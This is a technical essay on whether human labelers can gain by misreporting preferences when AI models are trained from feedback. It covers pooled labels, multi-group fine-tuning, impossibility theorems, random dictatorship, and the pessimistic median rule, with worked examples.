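So one liar can destroy nearly all the welfare only when welfare per person was low to begin with. One liar could not have done this to a hundred people who strongly preferred $a$.

This weakens the reply that averaging is just as bad. Averaging dilutes each false report as the number of labelers grows, unlike the worst-off rule in the example of people on a line. The dilution depends on the cap, though, because without one a single person can claim a preference strong enough to outweigh any number of others. Averaging also protects poorly against groups. If ten of 100 labelers lie together, the bound is ten times larger than for a single liar, and adding more labelers doesn't reduce it if a tenth of them are still lying together.

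### When the developer pools the labels

Both examples assume a separate reward for each labeler. Exaggeration works differently in the standard pipeline, which pools everyone's comparisons. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find that when labels are noisy, every labeler gains by reporting stronger preferences than they have, whatever the others do. This incentive disappears when labels show only which response a person prefers.

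The derivation takes a few steps. Let $z$ stand for a question, meaning a prompt with two candidate responses, and let $d_z$ be the first response's feature vector minus the second's. Labeler $i$'s true reward gap on the question is $g_i(z)=\langle\theta_i^*,d_z\rangle$. Wojtowicz and colleagues suppose that the trained model, with fitted parameter $\hat\theta$, faces questions of the same kind and picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,d_z\rangle)$. They measure the labeler's utility relative to a coin flip:

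$$U_i=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[g_i(z)\Big(\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,d_z\rangle)-\tfrac12\Big)\Big].$$

Let $\mu_z$ be the share of pooled labels that favor the first response. The fit is a logistic regression, and at the best fit the derivative of the likelihood is zero, which means

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\big(\mu_z-\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,d_z\rangle)\big)\,d_z\big]=0.$$

Taking the inner product of this equation with $\theta_i^*$ turns $d_z$ into $g_i(z)$. One can then replace the model's probability by $\mu_z$ in the formula for utility:

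$$U_i=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[g_i(z)\Big(\mu_z-\tfrac12\Big)\Big].$$

The trained model therefore gives each labeler the same average utility across the questions as picking one labeler at random for each question and copying their choice would. This holds even if the linear reward fits the pooled data badly.

Now suppose that labeler $j$ supplies a fixed share $\lambda_j$ of the labels on every question and labels as a person with parameter $\tilde\theta_j$ would. Then $\mu_z=\sum_j\lambda_j\,\sigma(\langle\tilde\theta_j,d_z\rangle)$, and labeler $i$'s report affects only one term of the sum. If they report $\nu\theta_i^*$, their true preferences multiplied by $\nu$, that term contributes

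$$\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[g_i(z)\Big(\sigma\big(\nu g_i(z)\big)-\tfrac12\Big)\Big]$$

to their utility. Its derivative in $\nu$ is $\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_z[g_i(z)^2\,\sigma'(\nu g_i(z))]$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$ and is always positive. So the labeler gains from every increase in $\nu$ unless they are indifferent on every question. No report is the best one, because a slightly more intense one always does better.

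On a question with a true gap of 1, an honest labeler adds $0.23\lambda_i$ to their own utility, while one who claims a gap of 3 adds $0.45\lambda_i$. This amount approaches $0.5\lambda_i$ as the share of choices the labeler makes against their own preference approaches zero.

Labelers have no incentive to exaggerate if each label records only the direction of a preference. The labeler then chooses either 1 or 0 on each question in place of $\sigma(\nu g_i(z))$. Their term is largest when they choose 1 wherever $g_i(z)$ is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, which is an honest vote. Training then amounts to voting on each question separately, and a lie on any question can only hurt the labeler who tells it. When everyone supplies the same share of labels on every question, the result has the same expected utilities as random dictatorship.

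A labeler who fully follows the incentive to exaggerate always picks the response they really prefer, which is what a developer's instructions would ask for anyway. The exaggeration also gains them little. Going from honest noise to perfect consistency gains the labeler $\lambda_i\,|g_i(z)|\,\sigma(-|g_i(z)|)$ on a question. This is small when the gap is small, because the labeler barely prefers one response, and when the gap is large, because an honest labeler already chooses almost perfectly. It peaks at about $0.28\lambda_i$, for a gap near 1.3. Among 100 labelers with equal shares, no misreport can gain more than 0.0028 per question. Pooling limits each person to their share of the labels, so an extreme report can't outweigh the rest, whereas it can when the developer adds up fitted rewards.

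Wojtowicz and colleagues give their own bound on the distance between training with noisy labels and the noiseless limit. The bound shrinks exponentially as each labeler's smallest reward gap grows, so it is almost useless if a labeler is nearly indifferent on even one question. By the formula for the gain, though, near-ties give labelers little reason to exaggerate.

Small individual gains from exaggerating can still add up to a large change when everyone exaggerates. Suppose three labelers slightly prefer the first of two responses, with a utility gap of 0.2, and a fourth strongly prefers the second, with a gap of 3. Honest noisy labels lead the model to pick the second response about 58% of the time, because the three labelers' weak preferences make their choices nearly random. If all four always choose the response they prefer, the model picks the second only 25% of the time, and average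 utility relative to a coin flip falls from 0.05 to $-0.15$. The noise in the honest labels carried information about who cared most, and the three labelers lose nothing by removing it.

### Sampling responses and picking a winner

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, reports that pooled training gives annotators reasons to misreport because it acts as a Borda count when labelers differ in ways that the algorithm cannot observe. It credits the finding to Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on distributional preference learning. This seems at first to contradict the result about labels that show only direction, since a Borda count uses only the direction of each comparison and so might seem safe by the argument above.

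Suppose three labelers compare every pair among the responses A, B, C and D. Labelers 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, D, and labeler 3 prefers B to A but otherwise agrees. A response gets one point each time a labeler prefers it to another, so A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If labeler 3 pretends that A is the worst, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7, although two of the three labelers prefer A to B. Labeler 3 lied only about the direction of two comparisons and never exaggerated the strength of a preference.

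The two results differ in how the model uses the fitted reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a model that samples its responses with the fitted probabilities. Labeler 3's lie would then make B beat A more often, but it would do the same for C and D, and labeler 3 would lose more from that than they gained. If the developer instead trains the model to produce the top-scoring response, labeler 3 no longer cares how C and D fare against A, as long as neither gets the top score.

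The strength $\tau$ of the penalty that keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model determines which description fits better. When the fine-tuned model is equally likely to produce either of two responses, the trained policy chooses between them with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\tau)$. At $\tau=1$, this is the sampling that Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. As $\tau$ shrinks, the policy comes closer to always picking the response with the higher fitted reward, and people can start to benefit from lying about which response they prefer. Collecting choices instead of ratings is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to lie, which also depends on how hard the developer optimizes the fitted reward.

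### Groups that pay for one model together

The strength of the penalty also affects developers who keep the labelers separate. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a service that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city. Each group reports its size $w_i$ and a reward model $r_i$. The provider maximizes the size-weighted total of the groups' expected rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Rewards can't be negative, and each group's rewards must either add up to 1 or have 1 as their maximum, so no group can multiply all its rewards by ten.

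Their first theorem covers any group whose rewards for the responses are all above zero and not all equal. Without payments, such a group always has a false report that earns it strictly more than the truth, whatever the other groups report. The group understates its reward for the response it likes least and, if its rewards must add up to 1, adds the difference to the reward for its favorite.

With the usual KL penalty, one can see why this never fails. The trained model produces response $x$ with probability

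$$\pi(x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x)\Big).$$

When the maximum reward is fixed at 1, a group that lowers its reported reward for its worst response makes that response less likely and spreads the lost probability proportionally over the others, which it likes at least as much. For instance, suppose two groups of size 1 share an initial model that is evenly split between two responses, with $\tau=1$. Group 1's true rewards are 1 and 0.5, and group 2's are 0.5 and 1. If both report honestly, the model stays evenly split and group 1's expected reward is 0.75. If group 1 instead reports 1 and 0, the model produces group 1's favorite 62% of the time, and group 1's true expected reward rises to 0.81.

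A second theorem deals with groups whose lowest reward is already zero. For a wide class of smooth penalties, Sun and colleagues derive a function that estimates how the group's utility responds to changes in its reported rewards. Truth is not optimal if the function is nonzero for some response, and they argue that this is very likely. With the KL penalty, a small increase in the reported reward of $x$ changes the group's true expected reward at the rate

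$$\frac{w_i}{\tau}\,\pi(x)\,\big(r_i(x)-v_i\big),$$

where $v_i$ is what the group currently expects from the model. The group gains by overstating any response better than $v_i$ and understating any response worse than $v_i$, and so pushes its rewards toward the ends of the scale. If the scale's top is fixed at 1, a group that truly rates every response 0 or 1 is an exception, because it has nothing left to exaggerate.

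In these theorems, misreporting is profitable far more often than in the two-labeler example, because the KL penalty makes the policy respond smoothly to the reports, so even slight exaggeration brings a small gain. Without the penalty, labeler 1 had to more than double their claimed preference to change the outcome. If the developer maximizes the total with a KL penalty of strength $\tau=1/4$, and the initial model is evenly split between $a$ and $b$, honest reports lead to $b$ 27% of the time. If labeler 1 overstates their preference by a fifth, this rises to 31%.

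Sun and colleagues also tested two kinds of lie on Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta. In one experiment, a group that wanted harmless answers shared an assistant with a group that wanted humorous ones. In the other, one group wanted summaries of Reddit posts to be faithful and the other cared about their general quality. A separate reward model represented each group's preferences, and the group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To avoid retraining for every report, Sun and colleagues trained one model on each reward, blended the models' weights in different proportions, and used the rule to select among the blends.

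The first lie inflated the group's size by a factor $\alpha$. The second polarized its rewards by reporting

$$\tilde r_1=\beta r_1+(1-\beta)\,r_2,$$

which for $\beta>1$ subtracts some of what the other group wants. Both lies raised the group's true valuation of the chosen model, and larger $\alpha$ or $\beta$ raised it further. When Sun and colleagues charged groups for their influence, honest reporting paid best in every setting.

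The finding about size was nearly guaranteed. Inflating the size multiplies the group's utility in the objective, and the proof that overstating in proportion is safe applies to any set of candidate models. Apart from sampling error, the group's valuation of the chosen model could only rise or stay the same. The experiments are more useful for suggesting that the available blends varied enough for the lies to change the choice. They provide no evidence on whether real groups would lie, because reward models stood in for the groups and the researchers picked the lies.

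Polarizing is the more aggressive of the two lies. However much a group inflates its size, the other group's reward stays in the objective. Polarizing can remove it altogether, because the reported rewards combine, before any rescaling, into

$$w_1\beta\,r_1+\big(w_2-w_1(\beta-1)\big)\,r_2.$$

Under averaging, the larger group can cancel the other's reward with less exaggeration. When the groups are equal in size, the second group's reward vanishes at $\beta=2$. A group with 70% of the people can cancel the other's reward at $\beta=1.43$, while a group with 30% needs $\beta=3.33$.

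## The view that honest reporting should be guaranteed, and what the guarantee costs

Since people can gain by misreporting under both averaging and the worst-off objective, a designer might choose a rule for its incentives first and accept the welfare that results. Under a strategyproof rule, people who understand the training method have no advantage over people who answer honestly. The designer can also treat the reports as people's true preferences, for instance when checking whether the finished model treats some group badly.

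Guaranteeing honest reports can also protect welfare. In the earlier example with 101 labelers, one false report under averaging eliminated 99% of the total welfare. Random dictatorship, which follows one labeler chosen at random, would have had a 100 in 101 chance of picking one of the hundred who agreed with each other, so it would have lost only about 1% on average.

The need for a guarantee depends on how the algorithm is used. In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues called misreporting "not a major issue for chatbots", but they expect it to matter more as algorithms make more consequential decisions and the people affected openly contest those decisions.

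In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) gives a reason to accept less than a full guarantee. Manipulation usually takes effort, because people have to learn what others want and work out which lie helps, so limiting the possible gain may deter them well enough. This argument is less convincing for the objectives discussed so far, because under them some lies are safe even for a labeler who knows nothing about the others. Many common voting rules also don't limit the gain. Lederer finds that under scoring rules, which include the Borda count, some voters benefit only if they lie.

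### How much any strategyproof method can lose

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method loses at least $(k-1)/k$ of the best average welfare in the worst case, which is 90% for ten labelers. More data can't reduce this loss, because it arises even when every report is known exactly. They prove the bound for deterministic methods by treating training as an election.

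1. Take an election with $k$ voters and $m\ge 4$ candidates. Build a training problem with one prompt and $m$ possible responses, one for each candidate. Give each response its own feature, so that a labeler's reward parameter simply lists their reward for each response.
2. Turn each voter's ranking into a reward parameter: 1 for the favorite, $1-\delta$ for the second choice and $\delta(m-j)$ for the candidate in place $j>2$, where $\delta$ is tiny. Each labeler then likes two responses almost equally and barely cares about the rest.
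3. Run the training method and declare the candidate whose response it selects the winner. This is a voting rule. If a voter could gain from a false ranking, a labeler could gain from a false parameter, so a strategyproof training method gives a strategyproof voting rule.
4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one fixed voter always gets their favorite or at most two candidates can ever win.
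5. Suppose voter 1 is the dictator and ranks $a$ first and $b$ second, while everyone else ranks $b$ first and $a$ last. The method selects $a$, for a total welfare of 1, although $b$ would give $k-\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the lost share approaches $(k-1)/k$.
6. Suppose instead that only two candidates can win, and that everyone's top two choices are other candidates. Each labeler then gets at most $\delta(m-3)$, and nearly all the welfare is lost.

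The problem remains when the method produces a full ranking of the responses. Lederer considers voters who want the result to disagree with their own ranking on as few pairs as possible. When there are at least four alternatives and the number of voters is divisible by four, no deterministic rule can be strategyproof, treat all voters alike and respect unanimous preferences. A computer search produced the core of the proof, and a proof checker confirmed it.

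Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their bound to methods that use chance by relying on a simple form of Gibbard's theorem, stated in terms of lotteries over dictatorships and two-candidate rules. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives a broader version that replaces dictatorships with *unilateral* rules, which depend on only one voter's ballot but needn't pick that voter's favorite.

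The difference leaves a gap in the proof. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, every labeler has a different favorite, and all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Lotteries over dictatorships never select the shared choice. But a rule that draws a labeler at random and then flips a coin between that labeler's top two responses is also strategyproof. It selects the shared choice half the time, so it loses only about half as much as the theorem requires. The theorem still holds for this rule, because the rule does as badly as random dictatorship when the shared choice comes third on everyone's list.

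Gibbard's theorem also covers only rules based on rankings, whereas a training method can use the strength of people's preferences. Nobody has explicitly described all the strategyproof rules of that wider kind, and Wojtowicz and colleagues call doing so a long-standing open problem.

A direct argument gets around both difficulties. Let there be $k$ responses, and let labeler $i$ value only response $i$, at $s_i>0$. If $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$, labeler $i$'s utility is $s_i\,p_i$. A labeler who could raise $p_i$ by reporting a different positive value would do so, so under a strategyproof method $p_i$ can't depend on the value that labeler $i$ reports. Now suppose everyone's value is a small number $\eta$. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so some labeler $j$ has $p_j\le 1/k$. Raise that labeler's value to 1 and leave the others at $\eta$. The probability $p_j$ stays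 where it was, and total welfare is at most

$$p_j+(1-p_j)\,\eta\;\le\;\frac1k+\eta,$$

although always giving response $j$ would yield 1. As $\eta$ shrinks, the lost share again approaches $(k-1)/k$.

The loss arises because a method that keeps labelers from exaggerating has to ignore how strongly labeler $j$ cares, even when that labeler has almost everything at stake. In the direct argument's example, the best average welfare is only about $1/k$, so the absolute loss per person is small. In the election proof, the best average is close to 1, and almost everyone loses a lot.

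The number of labelers matters less if everyone's utilities have the same range. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen rescale them so that each voter's favorite candidate gets 1 and their least favorite gets 0. With three candidates and many voters, random dictatorship then guarantees about half of the best total, and the best lottery over unilateral rules guarantees more than 66%. The guarantee shrinks as candidates are added. For $m$ candidates, they give a rule that guarantees $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$ of the best total, which is only about 1% for 100 candidates. This is of little use for a chatbot, which has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, but it is relevant to a committee choosing among three policies.

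### What random dictatorship guarantees

If no utility is negative, random dictatorship with equal odds always achieves at least $1/k$ of the best total welfare. Let $\pi_i$ be labeler $i$'s favorite policy and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest total. Then the expected total is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i}\sum_{j}U_j(\pi_i)\;\ge\;\frac1k\sum_i U_i(\pi_i)\;\ge\;\frac1k\sum_i U_i(\pi^*).$$

The first inequality leaves out the utility each labeler gets when someone else wins the lottery, which cannot raise the sum if no utility is negative. The second holds because labeler $i$ likes $\pi_i$ at least as much as $\pi^*$. No strategyproof method can guarantee a larger share, so random dictatorship is as good as any of them by this standard.

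Random dictatorship can still be a terrible way to decide. Suppose each of 100 labelers has a different favorite outcome, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and all of them value a shared compromise at 0.99. Random dictatorship gives each labeler a 1% chance of getting their favorite, so their expected utility is 0.01, compared with 0.99 from the compromise.

The guarantee depends more on the number of different preferences than on the number of people. When labelers fall into groups whose members have identical preferences, drawing one member satisfies the whole group, and the guaranteed share of the best welfare rises from $1/k$ to the smallest group's share of the population. With two equally large groups, at least half of the best welfare is guaranteed, however many people belong to them.

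When utilities can be negative, even the $1/k$ guarantee disappears. On the coin-flip scale that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a model has negative utility for a labeler if it usually gives the response that labeler dislikes. They prove that, whatever the lottery's odds, random dictatorship cannot guarantee any positive fraction of the best welfare. The guarantee fails when one person or a small group cares a great deal and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

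Suppose on a single question one labeler prefers the first response by 198 units of utility, and 99 others prefer the second by 1 unit each. The first response gives higher total welfare, but random dictatorship selects it only 1% of the time.

| Where each labeler's utility is zero | Total from the first response | Expected total from random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| At the response they like less | 198 | 99.99 |
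| At a coin flip between the two | 49.5 | −48.51 |

The loss is 98.01 units in both rows, yet random dictatorship achieves 50.5% of the best total by one convention and a negative percentage by the other. An approximation ratio therefore means little unless we know where zero welfare is set, and comparisons alone can't determine that. The ratio of best to achieved welfare has no upper limit, because achieved welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the loss is never more than twice the best welfare. This is because reversing every choice a model makes reverses the sign of its total welfare relative to a coin flip, so no model's total can be lower than the negative of the best.

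Random dictatorship does badly in this example because it reflects how many people hold each preference but not how strongly they hold it. The person who loses out has a great deal at stake but is outnumbered, and protecting such people is a large part of the case for the worst-off objective.

### Menus that a labeler cannot enlarge

Linear rewards rule out many of the preferences that the voting theorems allow, which leaves room for more strategyproof rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues look for them by describing a model through its effects on people instead of its parameters. As before, $d_z$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors on question $z$. If a model picks the first response with probability $p_z$, its *impact vector* is

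$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac12)\,d_z\big], \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_i=\langle\theta_i^*,\psi\rangle.$$

Two models with the same impact vector are thus equally good for every labeler, even if they answer individual questions differently.

For example, suppose a model faces two questions equally often. The responses to one differ only in brevity, so $d_z=(1,0)$, and the responses to the other differ only in caution, so $d_z=(0,1)$. The possible impacts form a square with corners at $(\pm\frac14,\pm\frac14)$. Labeler 1 has the parameter $(2,1)$ and likes the corner $(\frac14,\frac14)$ best, where responses are always brief and cautious. Labeler 2 has the parameter $(-1,3)$ and likes $(-\frac14,\frac14)$ best, where responses are always long and cautious. In general, the set of possible impacts is convex, meaning any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible.

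A rule is strategyproof exactly when each labeler faces a menu of impacts that depends only on the other labelers' reports, and the rule always gives the labeler their favorite item on it. A lie can then only replace that favorite with another item from the same menu. Conversely, for any strategyproof rule, the menu is the set of all impacts the labeler could bring about with some report. Honest reporting must already give the labeler the best of these, since otherwise they would gain by lying.

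Averaging fails this test in the example because labeler 2's menu contains a better item than the one they get by reporting honestly. When both labelers are honest, their average parameter is $(\frac12,2)$, so the rule picks $(\frac14,\frac14)$ and labeler 2 gets $\frac12$. If labeler 2 reports triple their true parameter, the rule picks $(-\frac14,\frac14)$ and they get 1.

Under random dictatorship with equal odds, each labeler determines half of the expected impact. Labeler 1's menu is a square half as wide as the original, and labeler 2's favorite determines its position. Labeler 1's best point in that square is $(0,\frac14)$, which they get by reporting honestly, and exaggerating cannot make the square larger.

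### Voting question by question

Designing rules directly from menus is hard because one outcome has to be every labeler's favorite on their own menu at the same time. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore turn to a family of rules that are easier to build. Each labeler's reported parameter determines which response they would choose on each question, and that choice counts as their vote. The designer decides in advance how the votes on each question set the probability $p_z$, but an extra vote for a response must never make that response less likely, and the model must follow a unanimous vote.

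Every such rule is strategyproof for the same reason that pooled training is when labels show only direction. On each question, a labeler's vote for the response they prefer either moves $p_z$ the way they want or leaves it unchanged. Exaggeration has no effect, since tripling a parameter doesn't change any vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out because each question has only two possible responses.

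Majority voting on each question belongs to this family. So does random dictatorship, which picks each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes, where each vote is weighted by the voter's chance of being drawn. The two can differ greatly. If 60% of people prefer one response and everyone cares equally, majority voting always picks that response. Random dictatorship with equal odds picks it 60% of the time, so it achieves only a fifth of the best possible improvement over a coin flip.

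Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can usually give every labeler the same expected utility as a lottery in which the designer trains a separate model for each labeler and draws one at random. The lottery's expected impact is a mixture of the labelers' favorite impacts, so it lies in the convex set. If it is not on the edge of the set, some reward parameter produces exactly that impact.

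With labelers 1 and 2, the target $(0,\frac14)$ lies on the edge because both want caution, so the model would have to be cautious every time. Parameters such as $(0,5)$ come close, giving a cautious response 99.3% of the time. If we add a third labeler who wants brief responses and dislikes caution, two out of three favor brevity and two out of three favor caution. The single parameter $(0.69,0.69)$ then gives brevity and caution a probability of 2/3 each and reproduces the lottery exactly.

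In practice, the guarantee is limited because it covers reported parameters, which a designer normally has to estimate from a finite number of noisy labels. Estimation errors can make a labeler's vote wrong, and labelers can reduce that risk by answering more consistently than they honestly would, so they again have some reason to exaggerate. The guarantee also requires that the designer know roughly which questions the model will face and that the features capture what people care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues account for estimation errors directly in their median method, but its guarantee is only approximate.

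### What the guarantee costs on real preferences

Random dictatorship loses little when people want similar things. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the labelers' parameters, $\lambda_i$ labeler $i$'s odds in the lottery, and $D$ the largest distance between two possible impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that

$$\text{loss in average welfare}\;\le\; D\sum_i \lambda_i\,\|\theta_i^*-\bar\theta\|.$$

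To see why, let $\psi^*$ be the best impact for average welfare and $\psi_i$ labeler $i$'s favorite. By labeler $i$'s own standards $\psi_i$ is at least as good as $\psi^*$, so $\langle\theta_i^*,\psi^*-\psi_i\rangle\le 0$. If the lottery picks labeler $i$, the loss is therefore

$$\langle\bar\theta,\psi^*-\psi_i\rangle\;\le\;\langle\bar\theta-\theta_i^*,\,\psi^*-\psi_i\rangle\;\le\;\|\bar\theta-\theta_i^*\|\,D.$$

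The bound can be very loose. For labelers 1 and 2, it is about 1.27, while the actual loss is 0.125. It also counts differences in strength that cause no loss. If one labeler's parameter is twice another's, they have the same favorite model, so random dictatorship loses nothing.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured the loss on four sets of real choices. They fitted a reward parameter to each person's answers and found the model that would maximize average welfare. The losses below are shares of that model's improvement over a coin flip. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split.

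| Dataset | What people chose between | Loss from random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Two responses from a language model | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Two groups to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

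These losses are substantial but far from the worst case. Community Alignment has 2,387 annotators, so even with nonnegative utilities the $1/k$ guarantee would ensure only 0.04% of the best welfare. Random dictatorship kept 74% of the improvement over a coin flip.

Ordinary disagreement is enough to produce losses this large. If everybody cared equally about every question, random dictatorship would keep a share $M_z$ of the best improvement on a question with majority margin $M_z$. Over many questions, it would lose at most $1-M$, where $M$ is the average margin. That gives ceilings of 34% for kidney allocation, 40% for Community Alignment, 48% for food rescue and 59% for Moral Machine. All four measured losses are lower, which can happen because margins vary between questions and because people may care more about the questions on which they agree.

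Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to agreement among people in the kidney and food data, who mostly share a view of which features should count in a recipient's favor and differ over how much. This explains less than it seems to, since the food data show a larger loss than Community Alignment, where people also disagree about whether a feature should count for or against an option. Most choices involve trade-offs between features, so two people can agree that poverty and distance both matter and still disagree about whether a poorer recipient who lives farther away should come first.

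The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. The fitted preferences predicted only 60% of the choices held back for testing, and their log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.005. Giving both options a 50% probability every time would have scored 0.693, which is better. Errors in the fitted preferences look like disagreement between people, so the true loss is probably below 41.8%. The food data come from only 19 people.

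Average welfare also doesn't show which people are worse off. On Community Alignment, some annotators would do worse than a coin flip under random dictatorship, as some would under averaging and pooled training. Welfare floors would prevent that but would lower average welfare further.

### Worst-case loss or measured loss

The rule with the smaller worst-case loss may not have the smaller measured loss. In the worst case, random dictatorship beats question-by-question majority voting. As one labeler's stake grows against 99 people who mildly disagree, random dictatorship's share of the best nonnegative total falls toward 1%, while majority voting's falls toward zero. If people care roughly equally, majority voting maximizes total welfare. It is also strategyproof, so the losses in the table apply to one particular rule, and another strategyproof rule might do better on the same data. Wojtowicz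 and colleagues don't report majority voting's loss.

A designer with data from the right population has good reason to give the measured loss more weight than the worst case. The guarantee's worst case depends on an unusual pattern of preferences, and averaging also has a disastrous worst case when labelers lie. Comparing the two worst cases therefore doesn't settle whether a guarantee is worth having.

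However, the four datasets might not show a minority with an intense preference, even if its members had ten times as much at stake as everyone else. Apart from the people involved in the food program, most respondents judged cases that didn't affect them personally. Comparisons also barely distinguish strong preferences from much stronger ones. Someone with a utility gap of 5 picks the better response 99.3% of the time, and someone with a gap of 50 practically always does. The Community Alignment annotators made about 57 comparisons each, too few to tell such people apart.

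The most important comparison is with the welfare that lying would lose under averaging, which the four datasets don't measure. In the example with brevity and caution, average welfare under averaging is $\frac58$ if both labelers are honest and $\frac38$ if labeler 2 triples their parameter. Under random dictatorship, which guarantees honest reporting, it is $\frac12$. If only labeler 2 might lie, random dictatorship gives higher expected average welfare when the chance of that lie is above 50%.

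By this reasoning, the guarantee is more attractive for allocating kidneys than for training a chatbot, because the measured loss was lower for kidneys and people affected by the decisions would have more reason to lie. But in kidney allocation, a few patients could also have far more at stake than the people who outvote them. To check for this, a designer would have to ask people how strongly they care. If the answers could influence which rule the designer adopts, people would again have a reason to exaggerate.

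## The view that nearly honest reporting is enough, and the pessimistic median rule

Some designers of training methods share Lederer's view that limiting the gain from manipulation may be enough. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes exact strategyproofness as typically too restrictive and instead limits what a group can gain by misreporting. In its model, a group's utility is the probability that the trained model gives the group's favorite response. Each group then does best to name its true favorite, though it may still misreport how it ranks the rest. The limit applies in equilibrium, when all the groups are responding to one another's misreports.

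Kleine Buening and colleagues want to limit how much a labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the other labelers report. They want this limit to shrink as each labeler answers more comparisons. They also want to avoid payments, which they think are often impractical. They call their rule the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates).

### The rule, line by line

Let $z_\pi=\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]$ be the average feature vector of policy $\pi$'s responses. Labeler $i$'s utility is then $\langle\theta_i^*,z_\pi\rangle$. The algorithm has five steps.

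1. Fit a reward parameter $\hat\theta_i$ to each labeler's answers separately, by maximum likelihood.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, containing every parameter that the labeler's answers leave plausible:

$$C_i=\big\{\theta:\ \|\theta-\hat\theta_i\|_{\Sigma_i}\le f\big\},\qquad f\approx\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

3. Choose one parameter from each labeler's set and take the median of the $k$ choices separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate medians.
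4. Score each policy by its worst case over the candidates, $\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\langle m,z_\pi\rangle$.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure that the designer chooses. As before, each of the $k$ labelers makes $n$ comparisons. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ measures how much the responses in labeler $i$'s pairs differed. It is the average of $xx^\top$ over the pairs, where $x$ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The norm $\|v\|_{\Sigma_i}$ is $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_i v}$, so the confidence set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where the pairs differed a lot and wide in directions where they barely differed.

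The rule is called pessimistic because its fourth step uses the worst case. Some policies look good only because an estimate is too high. Scoring each policy by its worst plausible value keeps the algorithm from favoring a policy because of such an error, much as the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model does in ordinary training.

### Why only the signs matter

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature vectors available to the developer fill a box. In other words, the developer can set each feature to any level in its range, whatever the levels of the others. Suppose every range runs from $-1$ to $1$ and the algorithm knows all the reported parameters exactly. There is then only one candidate median $m$, and the algorithm maximizes

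$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j\,z_j .$$

It can maximize each term separately by setting $z_j=1$ where $m_j$ is positive and $z_j=-1$ where $m_j$ is negative, regardless of the size of $m_j$.

Take three labelers with the parameters $(2,-1)$, $(-1,-3)$ and $(0.5,3)$. Labeler 3 wants much more of the second feature and considers exaggerating.

| Labeler 3's report | Average parameter | Features chosen by the average | Median parameter | Features chosen by the median |
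|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,3)$, the truth | $(0.5,-0.33)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(0.5,-1)$ | $(1,-1)$ |
| $(0.5,5)$ | $(0.5,0.33)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(0.5,-1)$ | $(1,-1)$ |

Under averaging, the lie raises labeler 3's true utility from $-2.5$ to $3.5$ and lowers average welfare from 0.83 to 0.17. Under the median, the lie has no effect, and a report of 500 would have none either.

The sign of a median shows which side has more people, so with exact parameters and a box the rule is a majority vote on each feature. Labeler 3 already votes for more of the second feature, so reporting a larger number would leave that vote unchanged, and reporting a negative number would move it to the other side. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (2016) explains the same property using the example of people who share a room and report their ideal temperatures.

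This holds only if the rule uses one of the two middle values when the number of labelers is even. Averaging them, which is the usual convention, would again let labelers gain by exaggerating. If two labelers value a feature at 1 and $-2$, their average is $-0.5$, and the first can make it positive by claiming 3.

The box assumption is also why the earlier result, that a strategyproof method can lose a share $(k-1)/k$ of the best welfare, doesn't apply to this rule. The proof of that result used an election in which each response had its own feature, so $z_\pi$ was a list of probabilities. These have to add up to 1, so a developer can't raise one without lowering another.

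When features compete like this, the size of a median matters again. Suppose an answer has limited room, so that $|z_1|+|z_2|\le 1$. The best policy gives all the room to the feature whose median is larger in absolute value. If three labelers have parameters $(0.9,0.2)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,1)$, the medians are 0.9 and 1, so the second feature gets all the room and labeler 1's utility is 0.2. If labeler 1 instead claims 1.5 for the first feature, that feature's median rises to 1.5. The first feature then gets all the room, and labeler 1's utility rises to 0.9.

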